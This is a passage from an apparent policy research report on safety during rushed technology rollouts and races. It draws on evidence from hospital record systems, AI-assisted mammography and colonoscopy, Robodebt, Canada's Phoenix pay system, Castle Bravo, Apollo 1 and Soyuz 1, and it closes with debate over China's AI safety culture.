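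A larger comparison found no general harm from sudden switches. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) used data from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared 17 hospitals that changed to a new record system in a single day with 399 others in the same regions, over the 90 days before and after the change, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Deaths, readmissions and safety incidents did not change significantly relative to the other hospitals. Readmissions at the 17 hospitals did fall from 19.9% to 19.0%, and without a comparison group, researchers might have credited the software. The researchers left out hospitals that switched gradually, so they couldn't tell whether a slower change would have been safer.

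### Whether harm comes early and benefit later

The United States later used subsidies to drive the deployment of electronic health records. The HITECH Act of 2009 set aside billions of dollars for hospitals that adopted these records and used them in specified ways. According to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, adoption among nonfederal hospitals rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015.

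Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, related hospitals' adoption of electronic health records between 2008 and 2013 to deaths within 30 days. The study covered 3,249 hospitals and 15 common conditions in patients aged 65 and over, according to *Health Affairs*, a notice from its funder, The John A. Hartford Foundation. The researchers counted the functions in each hospital's system. Each function a hospital had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher, and each year of experience with that function was associated with a fall of 0.09 points.

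MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* reports that the average hospital began with 5.7 EHR functions and a death rate of 13.46%. On these estimates, its death rate started about 0.63 points higher than it would have been with no functions. That gap shrank by about 0.51 points a year and closed after about 15 months.

The results only partly fit a pattern of early harm followed by later benefit. The 0.11 comes from comparing different hospitals at the start, and those with more software may have had sicker patients. Each function hospitals added during the study went with a fall in the death rate of 0.21 points a year. If new software usually caused many months of extra deaths, these additions should have looked worse. Hospitals added only 0.6 functions a year on average, so most changed gradually even though national adoption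 was rapid. A hospital that took on six functions at once might have had more trouble.

Early harm may also be too brief to appear in annual figures. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of hospitals that changed systems, describes one hospital where reports of medication safety problems in children rose fivefold and then returned to their earlier level about three months later. Some of that rise may have come from staff watching more closely, because people who distrust a new system tend to report more of its faults.

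Published studies rarely find a rise in deaths like Pittsburgh's. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies. Only Han's and a randomised trial of automatic alerts for acute kidney injury found a significant increase in deaths. In a pooled analysis of 42 of the studies, the odds of death were 6% lower with electronic records. Hospitals whose rollouts go badly may be less willing to publish, though the reviewers' statistical tests found no sign of this.

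### AI in breast-cancer screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Of all cancers found at screening or in the following two years, radiologists detected 80.5% at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups.

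The trial's closest measure of accidents is the number of cancers that appeared after a clear result. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could explain the difference. AI narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out a 20% increase. Most of these cancers were probably not due to anyone's mistake. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of such cancers on the earlier scan.

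The detection figures make AI look somewhat better at preventing missed cancers than it was. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it (338 versus 262), but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. If the later count with AI had been 93, the same as without it, the detection rate would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for longer than two years. Finding them early may save some of these women's lives and lead to unnecessary treatment for others. The improvement was in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring.

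The conditions of the trial were also favourable. The AI's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, and the researchers published an interim safety analysis. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. All four sites were in Sweden and used the same AI system and type of scanner. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, recommends introducing tested tools cautiously and monitoring them continuously. A clinic that installed the same software to meet a deadline, with one inexperienced doctor reading the scans, could get quite different results.

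### Whether doctors lose skill when they rely on AI

Doctors who use AI for a task might get worse at doing it without AI, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others.

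Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them all, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping.

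The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous. However, advanced adenomas are rare enough that a study of this size could fail to detect a large change.

Busier doctors or a different mix of patients, rather than AI, may have caused much of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

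The results with AI are hard to interpret too. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, by about eight percentage points on average, so the lower rate suggests a change in the patients or the workload. Budzyń and colleagues instead think earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups already relied on it.

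*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
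|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, this group's later performance without AI was almost the same as at the start, so the doctors had apparently neither gained nor lost skill. This result is uncertain because the estimate doesn't adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase, and three of the doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the period with AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though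 the two studies covered different kinds of growth.

Timing might explain why the two studies differ. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. But in an outage, doctors would have been using AI until it failed, so like the doctors in Poland, they would have had little time to regain any lost skill. If many hospitals used the same supplier, an outage could leave all of them without AI when their doctors were least used to working without it.

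There is little other evidence on deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. In a Japanese study, doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, which a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide some loss of skill from relying on AI.

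### What separated good rollouts from bad ones

How quickly a hospital switches seems to matter less than one might expect. Pittsburgh took six days, while the California hospital switched all at once and Barnett's 17 hospitals switched in a day, both without a rise in deaths. The pace across hospitals may matter more. Seattle and California could find out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh before they installed their own systems. If a government had ordered every children's hospital to install the same software in the same week, none could have learned from another's mistakes. National targets with short deadlines, like those of AI Plus, leave less time for such learning.

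Testing is most useful when it includes the people and surroundings a system will depend on. The Swedish trial tested AI and radiologists together. The problems in Pittsburgh reportedly involved the time doctors spent typing and where the hospital kept its drugs. A test of the software alone would probably have missed these problems, though a rehearsal on a busy ward might have revealed them.

Fallback procedures could also explain some of the differences. Seattle kept an emergency route to its drugs, and Andhra Pradesh went on paying people who had no Smartcard. In Jharkhand, people without a registered ID lost part of their rations. These places differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the fallbacks helped. But a fallback is an inexpensive precaution that can protect people even when nobody has foreseen how the system will fail.

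It's harder to say whether compulsion itself does harm. Pittsburgh's hospital chose its own system, partly in response to a national report on medical errors, while Jharkhand's poorest households had no choice. The American incentive programme put financial pressure on hospitals, yet their death rates fell as staff gained experience with the systems. A mandate is most dangerous when it removes the old method before the new one works for everyone. A government can require a hospital to install a system and still let nurses bypass it in an emergency.

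None of these studies varies the capability of the model. The ration and record systems were not AI models, and the cancer-detection tools each did one narrow task. Language models, such as those from DeepSeek that Chinese hospitals have installed, handle a much wider range of questions and can fail in more ways. A health ministry could learn whether newer models cause different accidents by randomly giving some clinics the latest model and others a year-old version, then checking a sample of each group's decisions for errors.

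Even a large trial of this kind could miss rare accidents. The AI group in the Swedish trial had 53,043 women. If the system had a flaw that harmed one woman in 100,000, there would be about a 59% chance that it harmed nobody in that group. In a national programme that screened two million women a year, the same flaw would harm about 20 annually.

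## Official inquiries into rushed public programmes and races to be first

Official inquiries can often explain why the people in charge of a rollout went ahead, because investigators read internal memos and question officials. Trials can measure the harm a rollout does but rarely explain that decision. Six programmes have left useful inquiry records. Australia's home insulation and automated debt recovery programmes and Canada's new pay system for public servants were rolled out under pressure of time or money. The other three, one involving a hydrogen bomb and two involving spacecraft, were attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to get ahead of each other.

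### Home insulation in Australia

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Australian government offered to pay for insulating people's roofs, aiming to insulate 2.2 million homes and stimulate the economy. The Australian National Audit Office reports that the Home Insulation Program began on 3 February and was meant to run for two and a half years. The government ended it on 19 February 2010, after four young installers had died. Three were electrocuted and one died of heat exhaustion, according to Climate Control News, which also counts 224 house fires.

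Under the program, installers insulated about 1.2 million existing homes in just over twelve months, up from 65,000 to 70,000 a year. The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* criticises the government for offering an easily claimed rebate and leaving oversight to start-up companies. Some installers used reflective foil, which conducts electricity, so a metal staple driven through it into a hidden cable could make the whole sheet live.

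Ian Hanger, who led a Royal Commission into the program, concluded in 2014 that the deaths could have been prevented. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (Farnsworth, 2014) lists the seven significant failings he found. The environment department was ill-equipped for a program of this size. It allowed a dangerous product, relaxed its training requirements, and relied on the states and employers to enforce workplace safety. It had no robust audit system until after the first death.

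Officials had plenty of warning about the scheme's risks. *Best Laid Plans* (Padula, 2017) describes how the officials who designed the scheme were told to assess its risks but not to consult the industry. A committee of the Australian Parliament found that industry associations had nevertheless warned of fire and electric shock as early as February 2009, and that in April consultants had warned of the risks of a rapid rollout. The industry also asked for compulsory training but didn't get it because of the "tight time frame", according to a summary of the Queensland coroner's findings in the Tasmanian Times.

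The first installer died in October 2009 while stapling foil insulation. The government then banned metal fasteners for foil, but it did not ban the foil itself until 9 February 2010, five days after another installer died using it, according to SBS's *Insulation scheme a 'recipe for disaster'*. The former prime minister and the former environment minister told the Royal Commission that public servants had failed to pass on serious warnings, while public servants said their deadlines left too little time to consider safety. Both accounts could be true, since officials who are short of time may also be slow to pass on bad news.

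The government could stop new installations in a day, but the insulation already installed stayed in people's roofs. Inspections continued for more than a year, and the Queensland Government (2016) notes that Hanger recommended a national media campaign to prevent further deaths. The program's sudden end also badly damaged insulation firms that had existed before it began. Greg Hunt, a later environment minister, announced payments to the four families and described a new framework for considering workplace safety whenever the government designs a policy.

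### Whether insulation became more dangerous

The program clearly led to more fires, but it is less clear that each installation became riskier. Before 2009, about 85 fires a year involved insulation. Crikey counts 197 fires among 1.21 million installations under the program. Dividing fires by new installations gives about 131 per 100,000 before the program and 16 per 100,000 during it. Club Troppo's *The Audit Office, 'Pink Batts', Venality and Perfidy* (2010) uses similar figures to argue that the national auditors had little evidence that officials underestimated the risk.

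This comparison is unfair to the old industry. The 85 fires included some in homes insulated years earlier, so dividing them by one year's installations makes the old rate look too high. Scott Steel, who analysed the data for Crikey, therefore tried several assumptions about how many of the fires in 2008 came from new insulation:

| Assumed share of 2008 fires from new insulation | New installations per fire |
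|---|---|
| 90% | 909 |
| 50% | 1,636 |
| 10% | 8,182 |
| Under the program, for comparison | 11,828 |

Under all three assumptions, the program caused fewer fires per installation. Later data from CSIRO, the national science agency, allowed a more direct comparison of homes in their first year after installation. Independent Australia, which defends the program, cites Steel's estimate that the rate fell from 47.3 to 13.9 fires per 100,000 homes. Crikey acknowledges that CSIRO didn't make this comparison itself.

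A government update reposted by Pattens said the program's fire risk had fallen to about 2.5 per 100,000 homes. Simon Birmingham, an opposition senator, reasonably objected that this was the risk after 150,000 inspections. Inspectors may have removed many faults before they could start a fire, and CSIRO found that 24% of dwellings didn't comply with building standards.

However, inspections probably can't explain the whole fall from 47.3 to 13.9. They would have had to prevent about 400 fires, twice as many as Crikey counted, or one for every 375 homes inspected. Before the program, only about one newly insulated home in 2,100 caught fire in its first year. The inspectors did choose riskier homes, so this can't be ruled out, but it is more likely that the fire rate fell while the number of fires rose.

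There is no similar comparison for installers. Four deaths in 1.21 million installations is about one in 300,000. At that rate, the old industry would have had one death every four or five years, so a few earlier years without a death wouldn't show that its work was safer. Hanger's finding that the deaths were avoidable doesn't depend on whether the rate rose.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax records to identify overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures, so the scheme often divided annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

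Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were out of work, and send them a bill. The arithmetic was correct, but an average doesn't show when a person earned the money.

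*Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for a Royal Commission, puts the illegitimate debts raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, apparently using a broader definition. Many people also suffered severe distress when debt collectors pursued them.

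Lack of knowledge explains very little of why the Robodebt scheme continued for so long. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. In 2020, it settled a class action and reduced all the debts based on averaging to zero. The Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality.

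The expected savings gave the government a reason to continue. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, ministers introduced the scheme as part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Government agencies spent A$971 million on it, not counting the settlement. As with the ration figures in Jharkhand, officials could mistake harm for success, because every false debt someone paid added to the apparent savings.

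Whether Robodebt was an accident is debatable. Its official purpose was to recover real overpayments, so the false debts were unintended at first. But officials kept using averaging after they knew it produced false debts, which makes the later harm much harder to call accidental. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

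### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 Canada replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 public servants in 101 departments and agencies. The new system, Phoenix, was supposed to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer pay advisers. *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) describes how the executives in charge put the budget and timetable ahead of what the system had to do.

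The government had approved C$155 million to build Phoenix, but in 2012 the supplier, IBM, said it would cost C$274 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions rather than ask for more money. They also decided not to test some other functions, and shortened the gap between the two waves of the rollout from seven months to two. Phoenix therefore could not process requests for retroactive pay when it started.

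The department had planned to pilot Phoenix in one department first. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule it without delaying the launch. The defects were good reasons to delay the launch, but the executives kept the date and never tested the system as a whole. The auditors checked 111 of the functions that Phoenix needed and found that 30 were missing. About a fifth of the others had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

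The staff weren't ready either. Each pay adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files before the government moved much of the work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The department expected advisers there to handle 200 each, and then 400 with Phoenix. Many were new to the job, and although the department knew by July 2015 that they could manage only about 150 each, it went ahead with doubling the centre's workload.

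On 11 February 2016, the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with departments that had simple pay arrangements and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives didn't consider this advice before they launched Phoenix in 34 departments on 24 February. A separate review had concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had approved its questions and list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The head of the department heard about Phoenix's progress only from these executives.

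Problems appeared immediately, but the second wave went ahead in April 2016. The share of employees with pay errors then rose from 30% that month to 51% a year later. By June 2017, outstanding underpayments and overpayments totalled more than C$520 million. Experience didn't reduce the error rate in that first year, probably because the growing backlog left staff too little time to correct mistakes.

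Phoenix was also hard to abandon. The government had eliminated about 1,200 pay-adviser positions, and its contingency plan kept Phoenix running in almost every scenario. After the audit, the Treasury Board Secretariat agreed to carry out independent reviews before the main decisions in future government-wide technology projects.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tonnes of TNT. Brookings reports that the bomb's designers had predicted five or six megatons. They underestimated the yield because they expected only one isotope, which made up 40% of the lithium fuel, to feed the reaction, but much of the other lithium fed it too.

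The test was part of a race with the Soviet Union. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explain that in August 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device that it could make into a bomb. The United States had tested a more powerful device, called Mike, in 1952, but it weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. American scientists therefore had orders to produce, as soon as possible, a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

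Sources disagree about how surprising the yield was. Restricted Data (2013), a blog about nuclear history, gives six megatons as the highest prediction. Kunkle and Ristvet cite a message sent eleven days before the test that gave 15 megatons as an upper limit for safety planning, although the designers did not expect a yield that high. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, so he was not disinterested. But his account doesn't excuse the planners, because it means they had reason to prepare for an explosion as large as the one that occurred.

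Even that warning didn't cover the danger from fallout. The scientists expected little of the radioactive material that reached the stratosphere to come down nearby, but a great deal of it did. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a smaller explosion would also have contaminated inhabited islands, because its cloud would have been nearly as large. They mainly compare Bravo with Union, a later seven-megaton test that gave Rongelap Atoll less than 2% of the radiation Bravo did. But Union exploded on a barge instead of a reef, so it produced fewer heavy particles. A smaller Bravo would probably have contaminated the islands, but it's hard to say how badly.

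The Mike test had also made planners less careful. In 1952 they had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before the explosion, and little fallout was found afterwards. Partly for that reason, and partly to save money, they tried to avoid evacuations in 1954. But the 1952 result was little guide to the next test, which involved a different bomb and different weather.

The response to the fallout was slow. A radiation monitor on Rongerik Atoll went off its scale on the first afternoon, and the message reached the task force's command ship about nine hours after the explosion. Commanders doubted the reading because an aircraft had reported no contamination in the area. They did not know that the aircraft had never flown there. That evening they ordered two survey flights, but the orders sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours. A destroyer picked up most of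 the people on Rongelap two days after the fallout had begun. By then they had received roughly 33 times the dose the task force allowed its own personnel.

Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed island residents. The total appears to include 28 American servicemen and 401 people on Ailuk Atoll. Commanders decided not to evacuate Ailuk, although two ships were available. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger area, and one of its 23 crew members died that September.

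More tests later that month dropped further fallout on Rongelap. Its people returned in 1957, when the radiation there was still about eight times the normal level. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* says people have linked the public reaction to the tests with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, though the treaty came nine years later and had other causes.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

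Thirteen years later, the race to the Moon led to two fatal accidents within three months. On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft in Florida when a fire broke out. Poisonous gases killed them before anyone could open the hatch.

NASA's review board never identified the exact source of the fire, but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. It found that the fire spread because the cabin was full of nylon netting and other flammable material, and contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove even under good conditions. NASA hadn't classified the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

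The risk of fire was known before the Apollo 1 accident. Oxygen-rich test chambers had caught fire before, the crew had complained about flammable material in the cabin, and an executive at General Electric had warned NASA in 1966 about the risk of fire. The head of the Apollo programme had criticised the spacecraft's manufacturer in 1965 for delays and poor workmanship. When the manufacturer delivered the spacecraft, it had not finished 113 significant engineering changes, and 623 more followed. NASA was preparing for a launch in February 1967, as part of its effort to land on the Moon before the end of the decade.

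After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. It flew no astronauts for 21 months. It still reached the Moon in July 1969, so the original schedule had left less time for safety than was available.

The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967 with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, aboard. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while the United States had flown ten crewed Gemini missions in that time. Soviet leaders wanted a success. They planned to launch a second Soyuz the next day, dock the two craft, and have two cosmonauts cross from one to the other.

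All three earlier attempts to fly an uncrewed Soyuz had gone badly. The first spacecraft lost proper control of its orientation and destroyed itself, a rocket exploded on the pad during the second attempt, and the third spacecraft returned with a hole burned through its base. The commission approved the crewed flight anyway. One of Komarov's solar panels failed to open, so he was short of power and had trouble steering. Officials cancelled the second launch and brought him back early. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve parachute tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

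Soviet investigators blamed the design of the parachute container. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer on the programme, later suggested that workers had left the container uncovered during a heat treatment, which coated its walls with sticky residue. In either case, the second spacecraft probably had the same fault, which could have killed three more people. Engineers redesigned the container, and the next Soyuz crew flew 18 months after the accident.

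### Ignorance and organisation

The following table compares the six programmes:

| Programme | What people didn't know | Sites or people affected | Time before harm was noticed | Who suffered | Whether it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home insulation | Which installers worked unsafely | 1.2 million homes | Eight months to the first death | Installers and householders | Yes, but insulation remained in roofs |
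| Robodebt | When people had earned their income | 433,000 people | About a year to heavy criticism, then three more years of use | Current and former benefit recipients | Yes, and officials later cancelled the debts |
| Phoenix | Whether the whole system worked | 290,000 employees | Almost none | Public servants | Not easily, with the old pay advisers gone |
| Castle Bravo | True yield and local fallout | One test site and several atolls | About nine hours | Islanders, fishermen and servicemen | Not once the bomb had exploded |
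| Apollo 1 | Where a fire might start | One spacecraft | Seconds | Three astronauts | Yes, for 21 months |
| Soyuz 1 | That the parachute would stick | One spacecraft, probably two | About a day after launch | One cosmonaut | Yes, for 18 months |

Poor organisation can cause harm in races as well as in rollouts. The harm from Bravo came partly from a poor understanding of the technology, since its designers misunderstood the fuel and its planners misunderstood the fallout. But moving people off the islands beforehand, as the planners had done for Mike, would have protected them without any better knowledge of lithium or the stratosphere.

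Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 fit the pattern even less well. Apollo engineers knew that materials burn easily in pure oxygen, and Soviet engineers knew that no uncrewed Soyuz had completed a successful flight. The Soviet engineers didn't know that the parachute would stick, but another uncrewed flight might have revealed it. The Phoenix executives similarly cancelled their pilot. In both cases, the people in charge lacked important knowledge partly because they hadn't taken the time to get it.

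The two groups differ more clearly in how many people they exposed. Each rollout affected hundreds of thousands of people or homes, while each space accident happened in a single capsule. Bravo was also a single event, but its fallout spread over hundreds of miles. A frontier accident may therefore spread beyond where it begins and harm people who had not agreed to take any risk.

Accidents in the races were also harder to ignore. NASA could not dismiss the deaths of three astronauts as an isolated complaint, so work stopped until engineers had changed the spacecraft. Each Robodebt victim had a separate dispute with the government, which made the victims easier to dismiss one at a time. But a visible accident doesn't guarantee a pause. The insulation program continued for four months after its first death, and the United States continued its bomb tests after Bravo.

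Rivals in a race also have a reason to hide accidents that others could learn from. In 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet Union didn't disclose the cause for 25 years. NASA already knew about similar fires, so the news might not have saved the crew of Apollo 1. Hospitals installing the same software, by contrast, can share what went wrong, as the children's hospitals in Pittsburgh and Seattle did. Phoenix lost most of that advantage because its two waves were only two months apart.

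### The problem of studying only failures

Governments usually order inquiries after something has gone badly wrong. Without successful programmes for comparison, three failed rollouts and three failed races can't show which kind of programme fails more often or how much each apparent cause matters.

Suppose a country runs 100 rushed programmes, and officials ignore a serious warning in 80 of them. Ten of those 80 end in disaster, and none of the other 20 do. Someone who reads only the ten inquiry reports will find an ignored warning in each and may think that ignoring warnings nearly always leads to disaster, although disaster followed in only one in eight cases. If officials had ignored warnings in all 100 programmes, knowing that a warning was ignored would not help us predict which ones would fail.

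With hindsight, investigators can search thousands of documents for the one that predicted an accident, but officials at the time also had many warnings about things that never happened. The strongest evidence comes from warnings that were specific and offered a practical alternative, such as Gartner's advice to start Phoenix in a few departments.

Investigators may also have political or institutional interests. A conservative government ordered the inquiry into Labor's insulation program, and a Labor government ordered the one into its conservative predecessors' Robodebt scheme. SBS notes that the insulation inquiry was to examine how the Labor government had handled safety. This political background helps explain why some failures get a Royal Commission and others don't, though it doesn't make Hanger's findings wrong. NASA appointed its own review board after the Apollo 1 fire, and Soviet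 investigators worked in secret, so much of the public account of Soyuz 1 comes from memoirs. Investigators' independence also matters in China, where the 2011 Wenzhou rail crash led to an official inquiry.

The American vaccination campaign against COVID-19 shows that a very fast rollout can go well. It began in December 2020, and within four months health workers had given about 190 million doses. Manufacturers saved time by overlapping stages of development and making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They still completed large randomised trials before the general rollout, whereas the Phoenix executives saved time by dropping their trial.

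Health agencies also kept looking for problems. Doctors and patients could report suspected side effects to a national database, and researchers compared the medical records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. On 13 April 2021 the agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. The main trial had given the vaccine to about 22,000 people, so at the rate first reported, it had about a 2% chance of including even one case.

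The pause lasted ten days, and the vaccine returned with a warning. Most vaccinations continued during it because two other vaccines were available. The monitoring allowed officials to act on a risk of roughly one in a million within weeks of the vaccine's introduction, though it didn't prevent the first cases. The Australian government, by contrast, took almost four months after the first installer's death to ban foil.

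A single success is no more representative than six failures, and vaccines had advantages that most programmes lack, including experienced regulators and decades of safety research. To find out how much speed adds to the risk, researchers would need to choose programmes by size and pace before looking at how they turned out.

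## Comparative studies of safety under state-led development in China

Studying a government's record across several industries avoids some of the bias of studying only failed programmes, because the record includes successes as well as disasters. China's record is especially relevant because its government has pushed coal, airlines, nuclear power and high-speed rail much as it now pushes AI. Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the results.

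### The view that China is the likeliest source of an AI disaster

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". They begin with Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War, which happened at a civilian power station while the superpowers worried about each other's weapons. The reactor's design was flawed, and its operators made a series of mistakes. If the comparison holds, rivalry over AI could distract governments from the risk of accidents in ordinary use.

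Drexel and Kelley point to haste, suppressed information and poor handling of crises. Kelley told Joe Webster in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that about four in five Chinese people are more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with 35% of Americans. She was concerned about a safety culture in which a technology's promise nearly always outweighs its risks, and about a state that encourages "disaster amnesia" to avoid a public backlash, though she did not think optimism was dangerous in itself. If newspapers can't report an accident, the public can't demand changes and engineers elsewhere may never hear what went wrong. Kelley also said that whistleblowers have essentially no protection, citing the treatment of doctors and journalists who raised the alarm about COVID-19 in Wuhan.

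Drexel repeated the claim with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which sees an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" for much the same reasons. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) acknowledges that China regulates AI, but still considers China's safety culture a greater danger than weak diplomatic agreements or industry forums. It suggests that outcompeting China in spreading AI globally may improve safety more than limited agreements with Beijing.

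Drexel and Kelley argue from examples rather than accident rates, and some of the examples fit poorly. Drexel cites He Jiankui, the scientist who created gene-edited babies, but he did so deliberately, and a Chinese court later jailed him. Kelley's remark that relatively few people in China warn about AI is also out of date. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study describes a significant shift in how China's AI community discusses safety. In February 2025 China launched the AI Safety and Development Association, which it presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) report. China was also encouraging AI diffusion at the time, according to the same report, so more talk about catastrophic risk doesn't mean that hospitals and factories became more careful.

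How American policymakers use the argument also matters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) complains that people use a supposed AI arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established safety standards, and cites Drexel and Kelley's essay in support. This criticism seems a little unfair to Kelley, who wants democracies to build safety frameworks and share lessons from their mistakes. It applies better to *Promethean Rivalry*, which urges the United States to extend its lead as far as possible and treats the risks of racing as unavoidable.

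### Why strong firms might help weak ones

China has achieved a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, Jeffrey Ding told AI2050, the programme that funds his project. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was trying to help India make flying safer, it pointed to China as a model. Ding started from the conflict between this record and theories of industrial safety, which emphasise democratic institutions, a free press and an active civil society, and so predict poor safety in an authoritarian developing country.

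Ding and Li offer an explanation in a study of nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals that the Review of International Political Economy accepted in January 2026. Their central idea is the *reputation collective*, a group of firms that all suffer when one of them has an accident. A meltdown in one country can turn voters elsewhere against their own reactors, so careful operators have a reason to care about what careless ones do abroad. Because excluding a careless operator wouldn't remove that danger, an international industry association lets it join, privately compares its performance with that of its peers, and helps it improve.

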